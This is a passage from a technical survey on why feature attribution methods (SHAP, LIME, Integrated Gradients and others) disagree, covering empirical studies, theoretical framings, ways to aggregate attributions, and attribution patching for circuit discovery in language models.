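Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients, LIME, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a weighted regression. They either increased the number of samples until the attributions settled or used well over the number usually recommended, so sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement they found.

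The first dataset, COMPAS, describes 4,937 criminal defendants with 7 features, and the models predicted whether a commercial algorithm had rated each one a high risk for reoffending. On a neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. Almost any two of these methods can therefore rank the features in partly opposite orders, but this result doesn't measure how often they do.

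On COMPAS, methods agreed most when measured by feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement, but unrelated rankings also score highest on these two measures. Krishna and colleagues treat feature agreement below 0.75 as non-trivial disagreement. But any two sets of five features chosen from seven share at least three, and random sets share 71 per cent of their features on average, so feature agreement barely distinguishes good agreement from chance. Rank correlation and rank agreement are more informative here.

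The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other on every measure and model to which they could be applied, and so did Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs consistently disagreed more. The formulas suggest this pattern, since the gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two methods multiply slopes by a distance.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on Californian housing data. The gradient and Integrated Gradients put 87 per cent of feature pairs in the same order. SmoothGrad and LIME did so for 56 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

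The second tabular dataset, German Credit, has 20 features for 1,000 loan applicants. Rank agreement was lower than on COMPAS, which Krishna and colleagues attribute to the larger number of possible rankings. The level expected by chance alone falls from 1/7 to 1/20. They also compared four datasets with 7 to 128 features using rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, whose chance levels do not depend on the number of features, and saw no drastic change. However, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed less with the other methods on the 128-feature dataset.

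Methods disagreed about as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, or more. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate with simple explanations. On COMPAS, the added complexity did not improve accuracy, which was 73 per cent for the network and 75 per cent for logistic regression.

For text, Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM to sort news into four topics and compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical text. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Both measures count a word only if the two methods give it the same rank, so methods can share many top words and still score low. The gradient and Gradient times Input, for example, shared 61 per cent of their top words. Krishna and colleagues therefore overstate the disagreement when they read the low scores as disagreement about more than 90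 per cent of the top words. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273, and KernelSHAP's was 0.113.

The highest and lowest agreement between methods both occurred on photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions that people had outlined in 1,449 photographs, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The gradient-based methods scored individual pixels, and the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. These two results don't isolate the effect of using larger units, because the methods differed too. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much more on photographs than on tables or text, which is stronger evidence of that effect, although the model also changed.

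### Transformers and language models

The LSTM is a poor guide to current language models, which are mostly transformers. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compares a bidirectional LSTM with DistilBERT, a transformer that is a smaller version of BERT. It applies LIME, Integrated Gradients, two approximations of SHAP, and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network. The paper explains 500 test examples from each of five datasets and measures agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

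| Comparison | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the five methods | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, sentences from film reviews | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients, whole film reviews | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Average of the five methods with attention weights | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The averages leave out comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant, which are close by construction. An average of 0.43 means that two methods put about 71 per cent of word pairs in the same order, and 0.11 means about 55 per cent. The drop for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT is especially large, and it comes from the change of model, since the dataset is the same. A user who found these two methods interchangeable on LSTMs would be wrong to assume the same for DistilBERT.

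On the LSTM, agreement was also lower for tasks that compare two texts, such as deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. It averaged 0.23 across all methods, including attention, compared with 0.42 for tasks with a single text.

*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, October 2026) found partial agreement between five methods on a newer transformer. The methods were SHAP, LIME, occlusion, Gradient times Input and one that multiplies attention weights by their gradients. The study compared each method's 20 highest-scoring words using the Jaccard index, which is the number of words two lists share divided by the number found in either. The index averaged 0.27, and individual comparisons ranged from 0.036 to 0.529.

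Two lists of 20 distinct words with an index of 0.27 share eight or nine words. Two random lists from a text of 200 words would share about two, for an index near 0.05. The methods therefore agree on some words (all five picked "metastatic" in an abstract about a facial melanoma) but differ on more than half of the list. On one abstract, the lists from LIME and occlusion overlapped no more than two random lists would.

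Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues also conclude that methods agree more where the model performs better. Average agreement was 0.34 on the cancer abstract and 0.17 on the abstract from the "general" category, where the model recognised only 6 per cent of cases. But they explained only one abstract per category, and the model had classified all five correctly. Their index for SHAP and LIME varied from 0.14 to 0.53 across the five, so the difference between categories could easily be a difference between individual abstracts.

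The evidence on generative language models is thinner. *DMDIntel* (2026) applied SHAP and Integrated Gradients to two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and the two methods ranked different words highest for the same sentences. The paper gives only a few examples and promotes a competing method, so its results don't show how often the methods disagree.

Disagreement between methods can also affect a study's scientific conclusions. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) compared the words that matter for a language model's next-word prediction with those that matter for matching the model to readers' brain activity. The researchers repeated their analysis with other attribution methods, and one of the reported patterns disappeared under SmoothGrad, which made all the models look similar.

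It is also less clear what the methods should rank in generative models. Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Attribution Contract* that each word a model generates is an output at one step and an input at the next. All six measures assume a fixed list of features. If one program scores only the user's prompt and another also scores the answer so far, their rankings cover different lists, and a low agreement score would partly reflect the choice of what to score.

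Methods that trace an output to training examples instead of input words show a similar pattern. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 of them on language models and found that methods agreed closely with others in the same family, such as gradient-based methods, and consistently less with methods from other families.

### What a low score leaves open

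Some disagreement comes from counting words separately. Suppose a review calls a film "not good", and one method scores "not" highest while another scores "good" highest. Their top words do not overlap, but both methods have picked the same phrase. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, found that comparing phrases instead of single words reduced differences between methods. Agreement also rose when they let the number of top phrases vary from text to text instead of fixing $k$.

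*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studied language models that explain their own decisions. It checked whether the features a model listed as important were the ones it proposed changing to reverse its decision. In most settings, the match was worse when the features were single words than when they were whole attributes of a record, such as a product's name.

Measured agreement also depends on the metric. Krishna and colleagues tried a softer version of rank agreement that gives partial credit when two methods rank a shared feature slightly differently. In the loan example, one method ranks debt second and the other ranks it third, and partial credit raises the score from 0.33 to 0.56. Agreement on COMPAS also rose, though the researchers still describe overall disagreement as moderate to high.

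Measures that cover the whole ranking, such as Kendall's $\tau$, also give as much weight to the order of "of" and "the" as to the order of "awful" and "dull". Neely and colleagues note that a few strongly positive or negative words usually determine the sentiment of a review, and that even human annotators would not know how to rank the rest. Two methods could agree on those few words and still have a correlation near zero over the full text.

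These studies don't show which method was right, because nobody knows the correct attribution for the models they used. Neely and colleagues make this their main argument, and say that several different rankings may be equally faithful, each describing a narrow part of the model's behaviour. They reject the earlier claim that attention weights are a bad explanation because they correlate poorly with established methods. By that reasoning, at most one of the five methods could be close to correct on DistilBERT, since the methods hardly correlate with one another either. The results are compatible with several rankings being equally faithful, but also with most of the methods being wrong.

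High agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are accurate either. In Bastings and colleagues' tests with planted shortcut words, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and Gradient times Input always scored the same on BERT, even where both missed most of the planted words.

### How practitioners choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study of what people do when explanations conflict. The 25 participants included 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for predictions on COMPAS, said how far the explanations in each pair agreed and, if there was any conflict, chose which one to rely on.

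Participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68 per cent of cases. The researchers chose the examples, so this figure does not estimate how often methods disagree. The paper also describes that choice inconsistently. The main text describes examples with high disagreement, but an appendix describes choosing the defendant with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods, which would make the explanations as similar as possible.

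When KernelSHAP was one of two conflicting explanations, participants chose it 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for Gradient times Input. They answered "it depends" in 38 per cent of conflicts. People from companies favoured KernelSHAP more strongly (80 per cent) than academics did (60 per cent).

Of the reasons participants gave for choosing an explanation, the most common (33 per cent) was the method's theory or how recently it had been published. Some, for instance, preferred Integrated Gradients because its paper seemed rigorous. Another 23 per cent of reasons were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Neither reason depends on the explanations in front of the participant. A method's reputation is also a doubtful guide, since SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all of Bilodeau and colleagues' tests of small changes.

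Another 32 per cent of the reasons participants gave were that one explanation matched their intuition. Choosing this way can lead people to miss flaws in the model, because an explanation that exposes a flaw will often look wrong to someone who expects the model to be sound. For example, one participant noticed that Gradient times Input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might be a sign of biased data, a possibility that someone who rejected the explanation as implausible would have missed.

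The researchers then asked participants about disagreement in their everyday work. Of the 20 who had used explanation methods, 19 answered, and 14 of them had met disagreement. Seven of the 14 resolved it with a personal rule, such as using their favourite method or the one with the best-documented software, and five had no clear way to resolve it. The paper's figure of 86 per cent comes from these 12 people. Its introduction applies the figure to all participants in the online study, but the 12 are 86 per cent of the 14 who reported disagreement and only 48 per cent of all 25 participants.

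The remaining two said they would measure how faithfully each explanation reflects the model. This is more principled, but they would still have to choose a metric. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares such metrics on tabular data and finds that they also disagree. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that a metric can reward an attribution for how many words it leaves in the text rather than for choosing the right ones.

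## Why methods disagree and when disagreement signals an error

A conflict between two explanations is rarely enough to show that one of them is wrong, because most methods describe the model over different sets of inputs, and each can be right about its own set.

### Eight methods as one kind of fit

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all replace the model $f$ with a simple function that imitates it on some set of inputs. The attributions are the weights of that function:

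$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E_{\xi}\,\ell(f,g,x,\xi).$$

Here $\mathcal G$ is the class of simple functions (linear ones in this case), $\xi$ is a random change to the input $x$, and the loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$ at the changed input. The methods differ in the loss and in how they draw $\xi$, which determines the neighbourhood.

For SmoothGrad, $\xi$ is Gaussian noise and the loss is the squared difference between the gradients of $f$ and $g$. Because $g$ is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere. The mean minimizes average squared distance, so the best gradient for $g$ is the average gradient of $f$ over the noisy copies of the input, which is SmoothGrad's formula. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero comes from multiplying the features by a random factor between 0 and 1 instead of adding noise. By the chain rule, the derivative with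 respect to the factor on feature $i$ is $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, and its average is the attribution.

| Method | Inputs in the neighbourhood | What the fit matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise around the input | slopes |
| C-LIME (LIME for continuous features) | Gaussian noise around the input | outputs |
| Gradient times Input | the input scaled by a factor close to 1 | slopes |
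| Integrated Gradients | the input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| LIME | features switched off at random, closer inputs weighted more | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | features switched off at random, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | one feature switched off at a time | drops in output |

Methods that compute attributions differently can still agree. C-LIME matches the model's outputs and SmoothGrad matches its gradients, but both converge to the same attributions as the number of samples grows.

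The framework does not cover methods such as Guided Backprop and DeepLIFT, which alter the rules for passing signals back through the network. These methods can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, so when one of them disagrees with another method, the cause may be how the network is built rather than what it computes.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A straight line cannot follow a curve everywhere, and Han and colleagues state this as a theorem about explanations that approximate a model $f$ with a function from a simple class $\mathcal G$. Let $d(f,\mathcal G)$ be the smallest worst-case mismatch with $f$ that any function in $\mathcal G$ can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its mismatch reaches at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$ in some other neighbourhood.

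The proof uses a neighbourhood along the straight line from $x$ to the input where the explanation fits worst. The mismatch at that input is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$, because no function in the class has a smaller worst-case mismatch.

The levelling-off function from earlier, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, illustrates the theorem. On the range from 0 to 2, the best straight line is $x/2+1/4$, which is never wrong by more than $1/4$. At $x=2$ the gradient gives a flat line at 1, which is exact from 1 to 2 but wrong by 1 at $x=0$. Integrated Gradients gives the line $x/2$, which is exact at 0 and 2 but wrong by $1/2$ at $x=1$. The lines from both methods are wrong by more than $1/4$ somewhere on the range, as the theorem guarantees.

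The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The neighbourhood where a method does badly may be one that no user cares about, and the theorem doesn't show that every method is the best one in some neighbourhood. The best fit in a neighbourhood can also be a poor one. For example, Integrated Gradients gives an average slope of $1/2$ along its path, where the actual slope is always 1 or 0.

Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods with a test called model recovery. If the model is linear, $f(x)=w\cdot x$, the method should return $w$. On continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass, while the other five methods return $w_ix_i$ instead. They therefore recommend the methods that pass, or versions of Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input without the multiplication by the input. For binary features they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, and for features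 with several discrete values they find none of the eight methods suitable. The user then picks the neighbourhood that suits the purpose.

This test favors methods that report slopes over methods that report amounts. For an investor, $w_ix_i$ is the amount each investment contributed. Integrated Gradients also no longer satisfies completeness without the multiplication. A method that fails the test is wrong only if someone reads its amounts as slopes.

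The choice of neighbourhood also affects evaluations. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country and explained 100 predictions. They then changed the features that each method ranked lowest, since these should hardly affect the output. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Each group did best on the kind of change its own formula uses, so the choice of change in a benchmark that uses only one kind largely determines which methods do best.

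### A protocol for investigating a conflict

Sarpong and Commey draw a general rule from differences like these. They hold that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share a value function (the rule for what the model outputs when some features are absent), a baseline, a path and a distribution of altered inputs. Otherwise it reflects the choices. They propose four steps for anyone who finds a conflict:

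1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same units as features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's numerical error against a run with a larger budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything so far matches.

The first step catches conflicts that are easy to overlook. For example, a classifier computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. A feature that raises every class's score by the same amount therefore has a positive attribution for the raw score but zero attribution for the probability.

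The second step also applies to two runs of the same method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, notes that occlusion's attributions change with its settings. Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on the baseline as correct behaviour. They see a fault only when researchers leave their baseline unstated or present an attribution that depends on it as definitive.

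The third step can reveal a real error. In Sarpong and Commey's example, $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$ with a baseline of 0, the exact Integrated Gradients attribution is 0.993. A program that approximates the integral with one gradient, taken at the input, returns 0.034. With five equally spaced gradients, each taken at the end of its step, it returns 0.58, and with 200 it returns 0.98. A researcher can detect the shortfall without a second method by checking completeness, the property that the attributions should sum to the change in output.

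Two methods that share every choice and have no numerical error will usually be the same method. If the rule about shared choices is taken literally, a conflict that remains at the fourth step is therefore most likely due to a bug or to a choice that nobody wrote down. This makes the protocol more useful for finding faults in the computation than for learning about the model.

Changing one choice at a time can help explain a disagreement. With the same baseline, Integrated Gradients and SHAP give the same attributions for any sum of one-feature functions, so if they differ by more than numerical error, the features must interact. Agreement does not rule out interactions, since the two methods also give the same attributions for $x_1x_2$.

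Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) prove in *GRANITE* that when two methods remove features in the same way and differ only in how they credit interactions, the gap between their attributions is a weighted sum of the model's interaction effects. When the methods differ only in whether they respect correlations between features, the gap comes from those correlations. Their algorithm divides the data into regions where the gap is small. On a model of hourly bicycle rentals, it separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon.

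In tests on three types of model trained on the rental data, three levels of splitting left 3 to 6 per cent of the original disagreement about interactions and 2 to 16 per cent of the disagreement about correlations. The regions add information by showing where the model behaves differently. They also change the comparison, because each input is now explained relative to its own region instead of the whole dataset. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smoothly varying effects may need many regions, which makes the result harder to read.

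### "They disagree, so at least one is wrong"

Herbinger and colleagues' illustrative model shows how this inference fails. The output is $3x_1x_2+x_3+2x_4$, where $x_1$ averages zero and $x_2$ is equally likely to be $1$ or $-1$. At an input with $x_1=x_2=1$, one method measures how much the average prediction changes when $x_1$ alone is known. The result is 0, because the effects for the two values of $x_2$ cancel. Another method measures the average change in the prediction when $x_1$ is replaced by a random value and everything else stays fixed, which gives 3. Both values are correct and can be checked from the formula.

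Disagreement does signal an error when both numbers estimate the same quantity. If two programs are meant to compute Shapley values for the same output and baseline, and their results differ by more than their sampling error, at least one program is wrong.

Disagreement can also expose an error in what users conclude from attributions. Suppose one explanation gives income a positive attribution and the other a negative one, and a loan officer reads these as "more income would help" and "more income would hurt". Both attributions may be correct, but the two conclusions cannot both be true for the same increase in income. The officer has therefore misread at least one attribution, and running the model once with that increase shows which conclusion is false.

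### "They agree, so they are right"

Agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are right when they were almost certain to agree. A theorem guarantees that KernelSHAP, run on every combination of features, equals the exact Shapley value, so a match only confirms that the code is correct. Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input also matched on BERT, even where both failed.

Methods with different formulas can also miss the same effect. For $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$, the gradient and Gradient times Input both give 0.034, and SmoothGrad with noise of 0.1 gives 0.038. A reader could conclude from any of these scores that the feature hardly matters, yet setting it to zero removes the entire output of 0.993. The methods agree because they all use the slope only at or near the input, where the curve is almost flat.

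Methods that compare the input with a baseline have the opposite weakness, since they can miss rapid variation between the two. For example, $\sin(\pi x)$ is zero at both $x=0$ and $x=1$. With an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, occlusion, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give zero, although the slope at the input is $-\pi$. Han and colleagues use functions of this kind to show this weakness in methods that switch features on and off.

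Agreement can still be some evidence. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compares equally accurate models and finds that when their explanations agree more, the explanations also tend to match the data-generating process more closely. That result concerns agreement between models about the data, whereas a practitioner who compares SHAP with LIME has one model and wants to know how it works. For that purpose, agreement is stronger evidence when the methods would fail in different circumstances, as the gradient and occlusion do in the two examples above.

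### Averaging the explanations

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, justify averaging with an equation. If $E_1,\dots,E_J$ are the attributions from $J$ methods, $\bar E$ is their average and $\hat E$ is the "true" explanation, then

$$\frac1J\sum_j\lVert E_j-\hat E\rVert^2=\lVert\bar E-\hat E\rVert^2+\frac1J\sum_j\lVert E_j-\bar E\rVert^2.$$

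The last term is never negative, so the error of the average is no larger than the methods' mean error. The average can still be worse than the best method. For example, if the truth is 1 and two methods give 1 and 3, their average is 2.

More seriously, the equation holds for any $\hat E$, even a list of random numbers, so it gives no reason to believe that a single true explanation exists. For the levelling-off function at $x=2$, Gradient times Input gives 0 and Integrated Gradients gives 1. Their average, $1/2$, is neither the effect of a small change nor the total change from the baseline.

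Averaging did help on a specific task. Rieger and Hansen removed the highest-scoring segments of photographs and measured how quickly the classifier's output fell. On four of five networks, the plain average beat each individual method by 0.5 to 3.3 points, where the methods' scores ranged from roughly 67 to 87. On the fifth, it tied with Guided Backprop. This result supports using the average to find segments whose removal lowers the classifier's output.

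Ways of combining explanations can disagree, just as the methods that produce the explanations do. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) rescales each map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before averaging, because methods use different scales. This stops one method from dominating, but zero and negative values no longer mean what they did in the original map. *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus* (2023) tested six ways of combining explanations on synthetic data with known rules and found that the result depended on which one it used.

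Averaging scores also hides disagreement between methods. If three methods score a feature $v$, $v$ and $-2v$, the mean is zero, the same as for a feature that all three score zero. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) uses this example to argue for averaging the rankings instead and adding a penalty when the signs differ. Publishing the spread next to the average would preserve more information, because readers could see which features the methods disagree on.

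*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) chooses the weights of the average to improve a stated measure of quality, such as stability under small changes to the input. This adds a criterion, but the result is only as relevant to the user as that criterion.

### Training models so that explanations agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues change the model instead of the explanations. They train a network to be accurate and, at the same time, to make its gradient and its Integrated Gradients attributions correlate:

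$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,\bigl[\mu\,s+(1-\mu)\,r\bigr].$$

Here $s$ is the correlation of the two rankings, $r$ is the correlation of the attributions themselves, $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts against accuracy, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two correlations. (The published formula omits the minus sign, without which training would reward disagreement.)

On unseen cases from Californian housing data, the share of feature pairs that the gradient and Integrated Gradients ranked in the same order rose from 87 to 96 per cent. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training did not use, the share rose from 56 to 79 per cent.

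The researchers checked whether the explanations had become uninformative by adding random features, doubling the total, and counting how often at least one of them ranked in an explanation's top five. The table shows this figure for SHAP, with $\lambda=0.5$ for the consensus-trained networks. If features were ranked at random, it would be about 98 per cent.

| Dataset | Accuracy, linear model | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, consensus training | Random feature in top five, ordinary | Random feature in top five, consensus |
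|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 17.1% | 12.0% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 8.7% | 20.4% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 16.0% | 9.5% |

The loss of accuracy varied. On the housing data, consensus training removed about half of the network's accuracy advantage over a linear model, and with $\mu=0$ the network's accuracy fell to 80.3 per cent, below the linear model's. Random features became less prominent in most comparisons, but on the housing data SHAP placed them in the top five more than twice as often with consensus training as without it. A network may actually use random features that happened to fit its training data, so the test does not show whether the problem lay in the explanation or the network.

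Consensus training also made the networks more linear. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made them similarly linear on the electricity data but barely improved agreement, so linearity alone does not explain the improved agreement from consensus training.

If the gradient hardly changes between the baseline and the input, slopes and shares really do support the same conclusions. This fits a conjecture by Günther and colleagues that only models that are already simple can have useful local explanations for every input. But the explanations describe the new model, so they don't show why the original one rejected an applicant. A bank that has already deployed the original model still has to explain it.

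Agreement between methods is also a weaker check if the model was trained to produce it. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest using consensus as a sanity check, but a network could learn to produce consensus without becoming easier to understand. They accept that consensus alone does not make a model more interpretable, and they did not test whether people judge these models better.

### Choosing by a defined task

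The task can determine which comparison matters before anyone looks at the attributions. An engineer who wants to know how small sensor errors affect a prediction needs slopes near the input. An insurer dividing a premium into shares needs a complete method and a baseline that customers would accept as fair. Han and colleagues conclude that there is no point looking for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood, and that the neighbourhood determines which fit is best.

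This adds information from the user that none of the methods contained, and it often makes the answer checkable. For example, the engineer can add realistic noise to the sensors and see whether the attributions predicted the result. Someone looking for reliance on particular words can first test the methods on planted words.

Defining the task may also show that no attribution is necessary. If an applicant asks about one specific change, for example, the bank can run the model with that change. Defining the task helps least with the most common question, why the model made a particular decision, because that question does not specify a neighbourhood or a baseline. Until the user says what the decision should be compared with, several conflicting attributions can be correct.

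## Attribution patching and which theorems reach it

Researchers who study the inside of language models want to know which parts of the network produce a behaviour, such as choosing "are" after a plural noun. They score the parts with formulas taken almost unchanged from feature attribution, and they fix the comparison in advance by running the model on two matched prompts. Unlike the loan applicant, they can also change one part of the model and see what happens, so the theorems affect them differently.

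### Circuits and activation patching

In a transformer language model, attention heads move information between words, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information held at each word. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and components in later layers read from that total. Every component therefore has a connection, or edge, to every component downstream.

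A circuit is a subgraph of components and edges that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. They call a circuit faithful if the model still performs the task when every edge outside the circuit carries values from a second prompt.

The corrupted prompt differs from the clean prompt only in what the behaviour depends on. For example, the correct next word is "are" after the clean prompt "The keys on the cabinet" and "is" after the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet". A metric $M$, such as the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is", measures how well the output fits the clean prompt.

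Activation patching runs the model on one prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from the other prompt, recomputes everything downstream, and records the change in $M$. Its other names include interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). A patch can either restore a component, by putting its clean activation into the corrupted run, or corrupt it, by putting its corrupted activation into the clean run. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching* (2023), treats restoring as a test of whether the component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and corrupting as a test of whether the behaviour needs it.

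Patching can only find parts of the model that respond to the difference between the prompts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". Swapping activations between the two shows which components determine whether the answer is Paris or Rome, but not which ones determine that the answer is a city.

Each patch also needs its own forward pass, which is one run of the model from prompt to output. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version with 1,200 attention heads, testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

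### Gradients in place of patches

Let $a$ be a component's activation in the corrupted run and $a+\delta$ its activation in the clean run. With the prompt fixed, $M$ is a function of this one activation, and restoring the component changes it by $M(a+\delta)-M(a)$. If $\delta$ is small, the change is close to the slope times the distance:

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)\;\approx\;\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

An activation is a list of numbers, so the dot product multiplies slope by distance for each number and adds the results. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, uses the right-hand side as the component's score. One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the network, so scoring all the components takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the GPT-2 XL example needs roughly 30,000 times less compute.

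Apart from its sign, which depends on the direction of the patch, the attribution patching formula is Gradient times Input with a baseline. The run that supplies the gradient is the input, and the other run is the baseline. Hanna and colleagues call the two formulas "essentially identical". Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, also class attribution patching with Gradient times Input. They cite Bilodeau and colleagues when they discuss feature attribution, but only hypothesize that component scores approximate the model in the same way as feature scores.

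### Scoring edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply the approximation to edges, a method known as edge attribution patching (EAP). The input to component $v$ is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ shifts that input by the difference between $u$'s corrupted output $z'_u$ and its clean output $z_u$. In the form that Hanna and colleagues use, the score is

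$$(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\nabla_v L,$$

where $L=-M$ and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$ in the clean run. A positive score predicts that corrupting the edge would lower the metric. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest absolute scores, because an edge that works against the behaviour is also part of how the model produces it.

The same gradients serve every edge, so scoring them all still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. According to Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, exact scores take two forward passes per edge for each prompt pair, or about 65 million forward passes for GPT-2 small with 1,000 pairs.

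EAP has the same problem as the gradient with functions that level off. In the earlier levelling-off example, suppose the component's activation is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. With the clean run's gradient, EAP gives the component a score of zero, although corrupting it would lower $M$ by 1. With the corrupted run's gradient, the score is 2, twice the true effect of restoring the component.

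Hanna and colleagues therefore combine EAP with Integrated Gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on $m$ blends of the two prompts' embeddings, $e$ (clean) and $e'$ (corrupted), and averages the gradients:

$$(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Bigl(e'+\frac km(e-e')\Bigr).$$

With $m=1$ this is EAP. They use $m=5$, far fewer steps than Integrated Gradients usually needs, and suggest that this may be enough because two matched prompts are closer together than a photograph and a black image. Averaging also lets researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a patch moves the model's output probabilities from their original values. This divergence works for any task, but EAP cannot use it because its gradient in the clean run is always zero.

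One common alternative is EAP-IG on activations, which Marks and colleagues proposed for circuits of learned features. It blends the components' own clean and corrupted activations instead of the prompts. It has to treat one sublayer at a time, such as all the attention heads in a layer, so the compute it needs grows with the model's depth. Another common alternative, the clean-corrupted method, averages the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs, without blending. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP and EAP-IG both need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one, which limits which behaviours researchers can study with them.

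### Which scores are complete

For circuits, completeness would mean that the scores sum to the total effect, which is the difference in $M$ between the clean and corrupted runs. Linearity means the same as before, with components in place of features. The checks below follow from the formulas and are not published results.

All the methods are linear. Whether they satisfy completeness depends first on which scores you add. Nanda notes that the scores of heads in the same layer add up to the layer's score, but that this fails across layers because later activations depend on earlier ones. If one head passes a value to a second head, which passes it on to the output, restoring either head restores the whole behaviour, so the two scores sum to twice the total effect. Exact patching also counts the effect twice. Completeness therefore makes sense only for a set of components that intercepts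 every path from prompt to output once, such as the whole residual stream at one layer.

| Method | Passes per prompt pair | Do the scores of such a set sum to the total effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching and EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | only if $M$ is linear in the activations |
| EAP-IG on prompts | $m+1$ forward, $m$ backward | yes for the input embeddings, generally not for deeper components |
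| EAP-IG on activations | $m$ forward and $m$ backward for each sublayer | yes, if the set moves together |
| Clean-corrupted | 2 forward, 2 backward | only if $M$ is at most quadratic, or by coincidence |

For the two path-averaged methods, "yes" assumes enough steps to approximate the integral well.

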